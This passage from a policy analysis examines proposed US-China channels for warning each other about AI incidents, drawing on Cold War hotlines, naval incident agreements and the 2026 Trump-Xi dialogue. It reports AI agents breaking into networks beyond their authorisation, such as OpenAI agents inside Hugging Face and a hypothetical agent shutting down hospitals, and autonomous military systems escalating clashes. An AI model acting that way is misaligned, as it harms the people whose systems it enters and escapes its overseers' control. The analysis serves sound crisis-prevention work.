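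A warning sent before the victim has traced an intrusion is much more convincing than an explanation offered only after an accusation, because a guilty government gains little by drawing attention to an intrusion nobody has linked to it. OpenAI, for example, emailed Services Australia about an intrusion the agency had not known about.

Independent investigators could also make a warning more believable, if they had enough access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both American AI safety organisations, but OpenAI set the terms of the review. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and that the review covered roughly the week of the breach. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Chinese officials would probably want more than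 this, and might want their own experts to see the records.

Another objection is that a government could carry out a real attack and then report it as an accident. But it would have to admit that the intrusion came from its own country, which a covert attacker usually tries to hide. It would also have to stop the operation and provide records consistent with the victim's. These steps would set back a spying operation meant to last for months much more than an attack meant to cause a day of chaos or test how quickly the defenders react.

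A government that launched an attack could call it an accident even if no official channel existed, and every real accident makes that claim more plausible. Reuters reported that OpenAI had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-September. A government's best protection is to accept a warning provisionally. It could hold off retaliating while it kept its own evidence, and grow more suspicious if supposed accidents kept hitting the same kind of target. The two governments can agree to exchange warnings without agreeing to forgive every incident they report.

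Warnings also reveal weaknesses. The sender admits that one of its companies has lost control of a model and gives some idea of what the model can do. A victim that replies in detail shows which of its networks are damaged and how well it can trace an intruder. A short first message can avoid much of this. OpenAI's email to Services Australia briefly described the weakness, listed what its model had been able to read, and offered to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence later.

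Beijing might worry that American intelligence agencies had learned of a weakness in a Chinese hospital network before the Chinese did. But American silence would be worse for China, because its engineers would not know to fix the weakness.

Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. Outside researchers revealed the German wiki takeover, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose it. If a prompt report could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers will probably want more time to check the facts. Governments could offer lighter penalties to companies that report within hours, but victims might then feel that the company had escaped punishment.

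### When the systems are military

Military systems are usually easier to trace to their owners. Beijing cannot blame a private company for a drone with Chinese navy markings. But a claim that the drone acted by accident is harder to believe, because armed forces are supposed to act on orders.

Sullivan warns that military AI will shorten the time between noticing something and acting on it, raising the risk that a system will start a conflict by mistake. Suppose a Chinese patrol drone misreads an American drone's turn as an attack and shoots it down. An automated system protecting the other American drones fires back, all in less than a minute. A phone call would come too late to prevent the exchange, but it could affect what people did next, such as whether commanders sent in crewed aircraft.

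AI might also give commanders more time to think. Suppose they have ten minutes to respond to a possible missile launch, and analysts need six of them to study the data. If AI did that work in one minute, the commanders would have nine minutes to decide instead of four. But if they believed the other side's systems were just as fast, they might feel they had to act immediately. Sullivan's warning is a forecast, and he gives no example of a conflict that started this way. CSIS's complaint that researchers have done too little to test claims about AI and conflict applies here too.

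Human control would address part of the danger. If both countries honoured the understanding that Bessent described in November, no machine could start a major military operation by itself. But the drone exchange might not count as major, so automated systems could still start a fight that people would then have to stop. The person in charge may also lack accurate information. A commander with one minute to decide, and only an AI system's summary to go on, may do little more than approve its recommendation. A rule for armed forces also would not stop a company's agent from shutting down a hospital.

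Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua CISS collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests the two countries break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, look for the risks in each, and agree on red lines. This could show, for example, whether officers see the original radar data or only an AI system's interpretation of it. Sun would also extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, though he accepts that experts must first decide which ones.

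A company's agent could also accidentally enter a military network. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. They might have only minutes to decide what was happening, but in July OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own.

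## Do communication channels work once a crisis has begun?

A crisis channel can let leaders learn within minutes that an AI agent has entered a military network, but only if one government sends the message and someone in the other reads it. Washington and Moscow communicated successfully in crises several times during the Cold War. Chinese officials have more often left American calls unanswered during a crisis, and the value of an AI incident channel depends partly on why.

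### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. At one of the most dangerous moments, Kennedy's advisers had received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted.

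The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis by four years. Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested one to American officials in 1958, and both Khrushchev and Kennedy expressed interest in 1960, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, and the Soviet Union included one in a draft treaty that June, but the negotiations then stalled. They moved quickly after the crisis. Washington renewed its proposal on 12 December, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

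Four years of interest produced no hotline until a near-disaster, so talks on AI might also drift until something terrible happens. But the governments were probably able to finish one within eight months of the crisis because they had already worked out roughly what they wanted. Early preparation can therefore help later even if it leads to no agreement at first.

The hotline's designers chose a teletype, which prints written messages, because they feared that a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. Writing also suited the Soviet Union, whose ruling committee, the Politburo, probably worked out most of its messages together. A phone call would have forced one man to answer immediately.

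The superpowers first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow supported the Arab states, and each superpower worried that the other would join in. Neither used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, although the danger was growing. Between 5 and 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages.

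The exchange on 8 June comes closest to what advocates want from an AI incident channel. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and Johnson was sending carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for an American intervention in the war, so Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin first learned of the attack from Johnson's message. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

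Johnson had also used the line to object to Soviet media reports that American planes were taking part in the war. He told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no such planes, and the Soviet media dropped the accusation. The message worked because Kosygin could check it. But he did not tell Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept working hard to deny the charge.

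On 10 June, Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten that, if Israel did not stop fighting within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The hotline let Johnson answer quickly. He made no threat in reply and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to calm American decisions, while Miller points out that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

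During the Six-Day War in 1967, diplomats could not keep up with the hotline. On 6 June, Johnson's reply to Kosygin reached Moscow 43 minutes after their UN ambassadors had begun meeting on the same subject. Later, a Soviet deputy foreign minister was so rushed that he phoned New York on an open line. An AI hotline would have a similar weakness if the official who answered it could not quickly reach the engineers who understood the incident.

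Later American leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he sent a message over it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

*Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War*, an article on History.com, says that Nixon also used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent the most alarming message of that war through his embassy in Washington, warning that he might act alone in the Middle East. The United States put its forces on higher alert, Moscow did not intervene, and the crisis soon passed, so it is hard to say how much the hotline contributed.

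### Rules for warships

Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships went to the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but the two navies had no serious incidents. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer, partly credits an agreement the two countries had signed the year before.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft flew low over ships and staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying close to an American aircraft carrier several times, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972, ships had to keep well clear of each other,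 neither side could stage mock attacks, and each had to give notice of dangerous activities at sea. The two navies also had to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. That drop is too large to be chance, but the agreement may not explain all of it. Relations between the superpowers were improving anyway, and the two countries signed their first limits on nuclear missiles at the same summit. Yearly counts from well before 1972, all using the same definition of an incident, would make the comparison more convincing.

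US-Soviet relations were much worse by 1980, which made the survival of the Incidents at Sea agreement more impressive. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and in April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the Harlan County, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the agreement's annual meeting in Moscow. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, naval historian Winkler (2022) describes how a legal adviser argued against this because the meeting was the place to complain about violations and Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went, turned down the lavish excursions and raised their complaints.

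In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement, and the interference stopped, as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. But the agreement did not prevent every clash. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

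The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* presents Chinese historian Yuan Zhang's argument that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing tension. That may be true, but the agreement was meant to prevent accidents, and the admirals could tell their captains to keep their distance without first settling the dispute over Afghanistan.

### Silence from Beijing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Serbia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said the bombing was a mistake, but many Chinese people thought it was deliberate. Jim Moriarty, who later handled political affairs at the US embassy in Beijing, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026) that Chinese officials took about three days to respond. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin did not speak until a week after the bombing.

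This is the closest US-China precedent for the kind of mistake Xiao and Dong fear with AI. An early explanation from Washington did little to calm the Chinese public, but disbelief alone did not lead China to retaliate with force. China protested and, as Kimmel notes, pulled back from dialogue.

The next crisis began on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the military held the plane's crew of 24 for 11 days.

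Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the foreign ministry would not take his calls that day. At about nine in the evening, roughly 12 hours after the collision, the ministry summoned him, accused the American plane of ramming the fighter, and demanded an apology and reparations. Moriarty remembers three days without a response, but both accounts could be right if he means a response on how to end the crisis, because Prueher says the two sides wasted the first two days arguing about blame.

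Chinese officials had reasons for their silence besides wanting to punish Washington. Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific at the time, learned at a seminar in Beijing several years later that the capital had received five different reports from Hainan. The navy, the army, the local party chief and the provincial governor had each sent their own version. Chinese participants told Blair that officials in Beijing had not known what to do.

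A warning had also failed to prevent the collision. A few weeks earlier, Blair had approved a message telling the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close to American planes. The American defence attaché in Beijing delivered it, but Blair never found out whether anyone passed it on.

Personal contacts helped end the crisis. Before it began, one of Jiang's aides had told Prueher that the foreign ministry did not always present an ambassador's views to the president as the ambassador would wish. The aide named two men close to Jiang, and Prueher had tea with each. During the crisis he contacted them when he thought his messages were not getting through. He also stopped arguing about who was to blame and eventually signed a letter that expressed sorrow for the pilot's death without accepting responsibility for it. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the wording was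 almost final by 6 April, but the Americans needed five more days to convince Beijing that it would not get better terms.

This case is some evidence that contacts made before a crisis help during one, though the evidence comes mainly from Prueher, who made the contacts. Jiang also had other reasons to settle. China wanted to join the World Trade Organization and host the 2008 Olympics, and Prueher thinks both goals made China's reaction more measured.

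The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) until a special meeting on Guam in September 2001, five months after the crew had gone home.

The MMCA provided for consultation but did not set rules like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, and the two governments disagreed about what such rules should say. American and Soviet commanders both wanted their ships to be free to sail the world's oceans, so they could agree on how close ships could safely come to each other. China objected to American surveillance anywhere in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considered the surveillance legal, and rules about safe distances would not have settled that dispute.

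Many of the Chinese vessels involved in later incidents did not belong to the navy. In March 2009, five Chinese ships confronted an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, in the South China Sea. One was a navy ship, two belonged to civilian agencies, and two were cargo ships that tried to catch the cable the Impeccable was towing. An agreement between navies would have covered only the navy ship. A channel limited to government AI systems would leave a similar gap, because private companies run many of the AI agents most likely to cause an incident.

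When American officials phoned Beijing about the Impeccable, "it just rang", according to Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later.

The Defense Telephone Link is mainly a procedure for arranging a call. One side asks for a conversation between senior officials, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. David Sedney, the American who negotiated it, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But when an American raised anything sensitive, he says, they promised to consult their leaders and nothing happened.

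In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as several military ones, including the MMCA meetings. Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume a range of dialogues, but they did not agree to restart high-level military talks until they met at Woodside a year later.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was used for spying, while Beijing said it was for weather research. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for an exchange, according to Caixin's *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat*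 (2023).

China did not cut off all contact. Two days after the balloon came down, it complained formally to the US embassy in Beijing (Boise State Public Radio, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*, 2023). Washington had also withheld contact to show displeasure, cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China.

Austin wanted to explain something the United States had already done on purpose, and nobody in China was in immediate danger. Wei's refusal is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials would ignore a warning that could help them protect a hospital from a runaway AI agent. But American officials could not be sure that anyone would answer.

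### A pledge that depended on intent

Governments can also talk and still misunderstand what they have agreed. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, but a stolen aircraft design could help both an air force and a manufacturer. Kimmel points out that neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

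Chinese hacking of American companies seems to have fallen for a time. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported fewer successful break-ins by the China-based groups it followed, but the decline had started in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces, so either might help explain the decline. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline might reflect hackers getting better at avoiding detection. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

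A promise to report AI incidents would be easier to check if it depended on what had happened rather than on anyone's intent. For example, the two governments could agree to warn each other whenever they learned that an AI agent running in one country had disabled a public service in the other. They might still disagree about who was to blame, but they would know when a warning was due.

### Why some channels lasted

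The Incidents at Sea Agreement had the regular meetings, narrow scope and value to both sides that Godek and Elmgren look for in a dialogue with China. But the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) also had regular meetings and a narrow scope, and China still suspended it in 2022, so those two features are not enough to protect a channel from a political crisis.

The two agreements differ most clearly in how much the weaker side wanted to keep them. Edward Melanson, a former member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the 1972 agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. After the clashes of 1983, Soviet naval officers worked hard to restore confidence at the next annual meeting.

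Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and might win it more money. Much the same benefit had given Soviet officers a reason to protect their link with the Americans. If he was right about China, the United States may have to choose between denying Beijing prestige and having a channel that Chinese officials want to keep.

Officials also need enough authority for the conversation. The Moscow-Washington hotline connected leaders who could stop a war, whereas the people answering the Defense Telephone Link could not discuss anything sensitive. But more senior officials can be harder to reach. Taking a call from Austin meant that a Chinese minister would have to speak for his government during a dispute, which he might not want to do before his leaders had settled on a position. A duty officer who only had to pass technical details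 to experts would need much less authority.

Routine messages would also give such officers practice. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchanged the notices that arms control agreements required. The centers were separate from the leaders' hotline, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains. If an AI channel carried ordinary notices every month, the two governments could see whether messages reached the right people before they had to rely on the channel in a crisis.

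### Why the successes are hard to see

Researchers have rarely studied hotlines. Simon and Simon wrote in 2017 that no earlier scholarly study had examined the role of the Moscow-Washington hotline in any crisis. They counted 11 known episodes in which the superpowers used it during the Cold War, but scholars had ready access only to the messages from 1967.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) surveys the communication links between nuclear-armed states but does not show how often they prevented escalation. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean found that people involved with nuclear hotlines have several competing ideas of what "communication" means. Researchers would have to agree on a definition before they could measure success, because a threat that arrives quickly and clearly counts as a success under one definition and a failure under another.

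The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because misunderstandings that officials resolve before they become crises may never enter the record. Suppose two governments have 30 alarming misunderstandings. Phone calls resolve 24 within an hour, and the other six become crises. A historian who studied only the crises would conclude that calls always fail, even though they had worked in four cases out of five.

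However, advocates cannot assume that those quiet successes happened. Some of the missing cases may be ignored messages that did no harm. Blair's warning before the EP-3 collision would have been one of these if the planes had missed each other. Governments that want to avoid war are also more likely to set up hotlines and answer them, so even if rivals with hotlines fought less often, the hotlines might not be the reason.

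### Leverage, indecision or a poor channel

In February 2023, Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate that China closed communication channels to show displeasure and reopened them to show approval. The suspensions after Pelosi's visit fit this description well, since Beijing announced them as a response to the visit, and Wei's refusal to speak to Austin also fits. On this view, an AI channel would give Beijing another channel to close when it was displeased.

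If China closed a communication channel during a crisis, the United States would be roughly where it would have been without one. It would therefore lose little by trying to set one up, provided it did not rely on the channel or make concessions to reopen it.

Advocates can reply that the older channels were poorly suited to emergencies, because a procedure that allows 48 hours for a response is little help when a network is failing. They can also argue, with some historical support, that the channels relied too much on the military. Diplomats ended the EP-3 crisis, and China complained about the balloon through the US embassy. But China suspended civilian talks too in 2022, so putting civilians in charge would not protect an AI channel from a dispute over Taiwan.

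Neither explanation fully accounts for the silences of 1999 and 2001, when Chinese officials were apparently waiting for their leaders to decide what to do. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysis of China in 2001, says Jiang, his foreign minister and his defence minister all refused to come to the phone. Chinese contacts have since told him that their system does not allow "that kind of free play". He says Biden also asked many times to speak to Xi during the balloon crisis, without success.

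Written messages might help with this. The Soviet Politburo also made decisions collectively, but it managed to answer Johnson in writing, several times in one morning when it had to. An American warning about an AI accident could list internet addresses for Beijing to block, and Chinese technicians could act on it while their leaders were still deciding what to say. Such a message would have helped less in 2001, when Washington needed Beijing to release the crew.

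Chinese leaders might still distrust the message. They have traditionally held that trust should come before crisis procedures, and they suspect that Americans use hotlines to escape the consequences of their own provocations. If US officials called to explain that an American company's AI agent had shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders could see the call as an attempt to do this.

American officials should also be careful about what they infer from Beijing's silence. Suppose Beijing would leave a call unanswered nine times in ten if it had ordered an attack, and eight times in ten if it had not. A president who put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent before calling should raise that estimate only to 53 per cent if nobody answered. In 2001 Beijing was silent after a collision that American intelligence believed was unplanned.

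Wilder's analysts had reached that conclusion without a call from Jiang. They knew that the Chinese pilot had flown dangerously close to American planes before, and they saw Chinese censors quickly deleting online calls to attack American diplomatic missions. They advised the White House to say as little as possible and give Beijing time to mourn the pilot and decide how to end the crisis. Knowing how the other government usually behaves can therefore be useful even when its leaders don't answer calls, and regular talks are one way to gain that knowledge. Waiting was still difficult, and by about the fifth day the White House was calling Wilder to ask whether he was sure.

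## Can the 2026 dialogue and incident channel be ready in time?

In 2001 the White House relied on analysts like Wilder because no senior leader in Beijing would take a call. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was open.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

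Interest in official talks revived in the spring of 2026, amid alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model from Anthropic. In May the newsletter Geopolitechs asked whether Mythos was restarting the AI safety dialogue. The model may well have helped revive interest, but Trump was going to Beijing anyway, and a summit gives officials a reason to look for something to announce.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, not AI. In September, shortly before the presidents met again, Kimmel found that there were still few details about the planned dialogue.

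The first talks took place in New York that month. On Sunday 20 September, economic officials discussed a channel for communicating AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But AI was one item at the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new bodies for trade and investment.

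Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

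On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the new dialogue had begun its work. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" a direct warning channel. If that paraphrase is accurate, the channel was still unfinished more than six weeks after the announcement.

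Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The American and Chinese announcements are almost identical. The table compares their wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

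| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

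In September both governments publicly committed to the same two things. That is an improvement on Geneva, after which each published an account stressing its own complaints.

The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". In an emergency, an American official might report an "SI incident", meaning an ordinary AI incident, and a Chinese duty officer might think that a system smarter than people had escaped. The two sides could prevent this by defining the term in a shared glossary.

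### Was there a round in November?

The American text refers to the next "exchange", which need not mean a separate meeting of AI officials. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the word as referring to the presidents' meeting in November. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the next "round", which sounds more like a meeting of officials. Experts who spoke to VOA also expected talks during or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

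English-language news coverage from November does not appear to record any such round. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. If the two governments count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, they met their deadline. Otherwise they either missed it or held a round quietly, perhaps with coverage only in Chinese.

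Two other meetings that month are easy to confuse with an AI round. On 12 November Beijing hosted a "political dialogue" on relations in the Asia-Pacific, with members of American political parties, business people and Chinese officials attending, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). The next day trade officials met by video for the first meeting of the US-China Board of Trade. China's commerce ministry publicised that meeting on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

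China announced even a video call on trade, so its silence about an AI round is some evidence that none took place. But a short delay would not mean the dialogue had failed. The Board of Trade first met six months after Trump and Xi created it, and trade in farm goods is easier to discuss than AI. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should put the leaders' understandings into practice.

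### What the presidents agreed about military AI

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two ways in one television interview. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Countries already use ship defences that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule based on his first statement would forbid this, but one based on his second would not.

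Neither version defines "involvement." It might mean that an officer must approve each attack, that an officer only needs to be able to stop one, or perhaps just that an officer set the system's mission the week before.

The Lima statement, which both governments published in 2024, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more, but the public evidence for it is weaker because it comes from Bessent. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the American government had not yet published its own account the day after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

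It could still be useful in a crisis. If Chinese drones attacked an American base and Beijing said nobody had ordered the attack, both governments would already have accepted that such an attack should not happen. That would make it easier for Beijing to admit a fault and recall the drones, though Washington would still need evidence.

### What counts as an incident

The September announcement left most practical questions open. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

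American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Each suggestion would produce a different channel. The table roughly shows which accidents would require a warning under each suggestion alone, if an American agent caused them in China.

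| What the agent does | National security threat | Unauthorised access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a public statistics website | No | Yes | No |
| Breaks into a company that hosts AI models | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Shuts down a hospital | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Enters a military network but damages nothing | Yes | Probably | No |

A rule based on harm would not cover the intrusion into a military network, which might alarm Beijing more than anything else in the table. Triolo's trigger would cover nearly everything but produce many warnings about minor events. Technicians could handle a few dozen notices a year, but ministers would soon stop reading them.

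The governments could therefore use two levels of contact. Technical staff would exchange short notices about any unauthorised access, and a senior official would call about serious harm or any incident involving a military system. This would fit Sisson's view that leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

Sisson's distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks is harder to write into the rules. A government would not report an attack it had ordered, but it might warn the other side about criminals using a stolen model. In the first hours it may not know whether criminals or an accident caused the incident, so, as Qi Haotian proposes, the first message should not assign blame.

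### Who answers, and what companies must tell them

Triolo thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. So far the treasury secretary has been the most visible American official, and China's commerce ministry announced the first talks, but neither role involves technical monitoring of computer systems.

The time difference makes night staff essential. In winter, nine to five in Washington is ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing, so the two capitals' office hours do not overlap. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes four people working 40 hours each and a fifth to cover the remaining eight hours, holidays and illness. Keeping both an engineer and a translator on duty at all times would take about ten people in each capital. That is a small cost for either government,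 but each would still have to hire and train the staff.

These officials could share only what they knew, and a company would usually know before they did. The announcements do not mention the company reporting rules that Triolo wants both governments to adopt first. Without those rules, even if Washington kept a promise to warn Beijing within 24 hours of learning about an incident like the Medicare breach, the warning could come almost three months late.

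A common reporting law for both countries is unlikely. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Two national rules could work just as well if each made companies report quickly enough. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments before it negotiates, as it did for the Board of Trade. He would ask companies and scientists which safety practices both governments could endorse, and what early signs of danger they see in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American officials could use the same process to ask companies how soon they could send a useful first report.

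Companies will also want to know what happens to the information, and neither announcement addresses Triolo's concern about protecting sensitive details. The governments could agree to use a warning only to contain the incident, not to support a prosecution or a new trade restriction. This would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns about a weakness in a rival's model cannot forget it. That is another reason to keep the first message short and agree on what else the victim may ask for.

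### A design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the most developed design for these arrangements in the month of the New York talks. Godek and Elmgren call it the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue and give it four functions:

1. agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
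3. set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
4. consult after an incident and review what happened

In the hypothetical case of the Chinese hospitals, the definitions would establish that the shutdown was an incident and how serious it was. Chinese officials would already know from the routine exchanges how American companies test their agents. The notification procedure would specify who called Beijing, how soon, and with what facts. During the review, experts from both countries would compare records to find the cause, and Beijing could ask further questions without first making an accusation.

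Under the September agreement, the dialogue could provide routine exchanges and the channel is meant for notification, but neither government's announcement mentions definitions or a joint review. A review could matter as much as the first warning, because many of the facts about the 2026 incidents emerged weeks later.

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with several subgroups. Appointed representatives would lead the talks, as they did in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an earlier series of high-level US-China meetings. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and non-military AI. Existing defence channels, including the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement and the Defense Telephone Link, would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. This makes sense because naval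 officers already know the rules for ships and aircraft, but communication through those channels has stopped in past crises.

The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Since definitions take longest, they could sensibly start with named contacts, as Xiao suggests, and a provisional list of reportable events. They would then add regular exchanges, and leave the full set of categories until they had real cases to discuss. The military subgroups could come later still, since a dispute over drones near Taiwan might otherwise stop warnings about threats to hospitals.

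Godek and Elmgren also advise keeping the scope narrow, but their own design is fairly broad. It has four functions, covers both civilian and military AI, and relies on several older channels.

### Which subjects to start with

*Promising Topics* (2025), by Siddiqui and colleagues, looked for common ground in existing American and Chinese documents. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 of these, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. They read them in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, using a classification adapted from one by Georgetown University. Two of them then separately graded each overlap between American and Chinese positions as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

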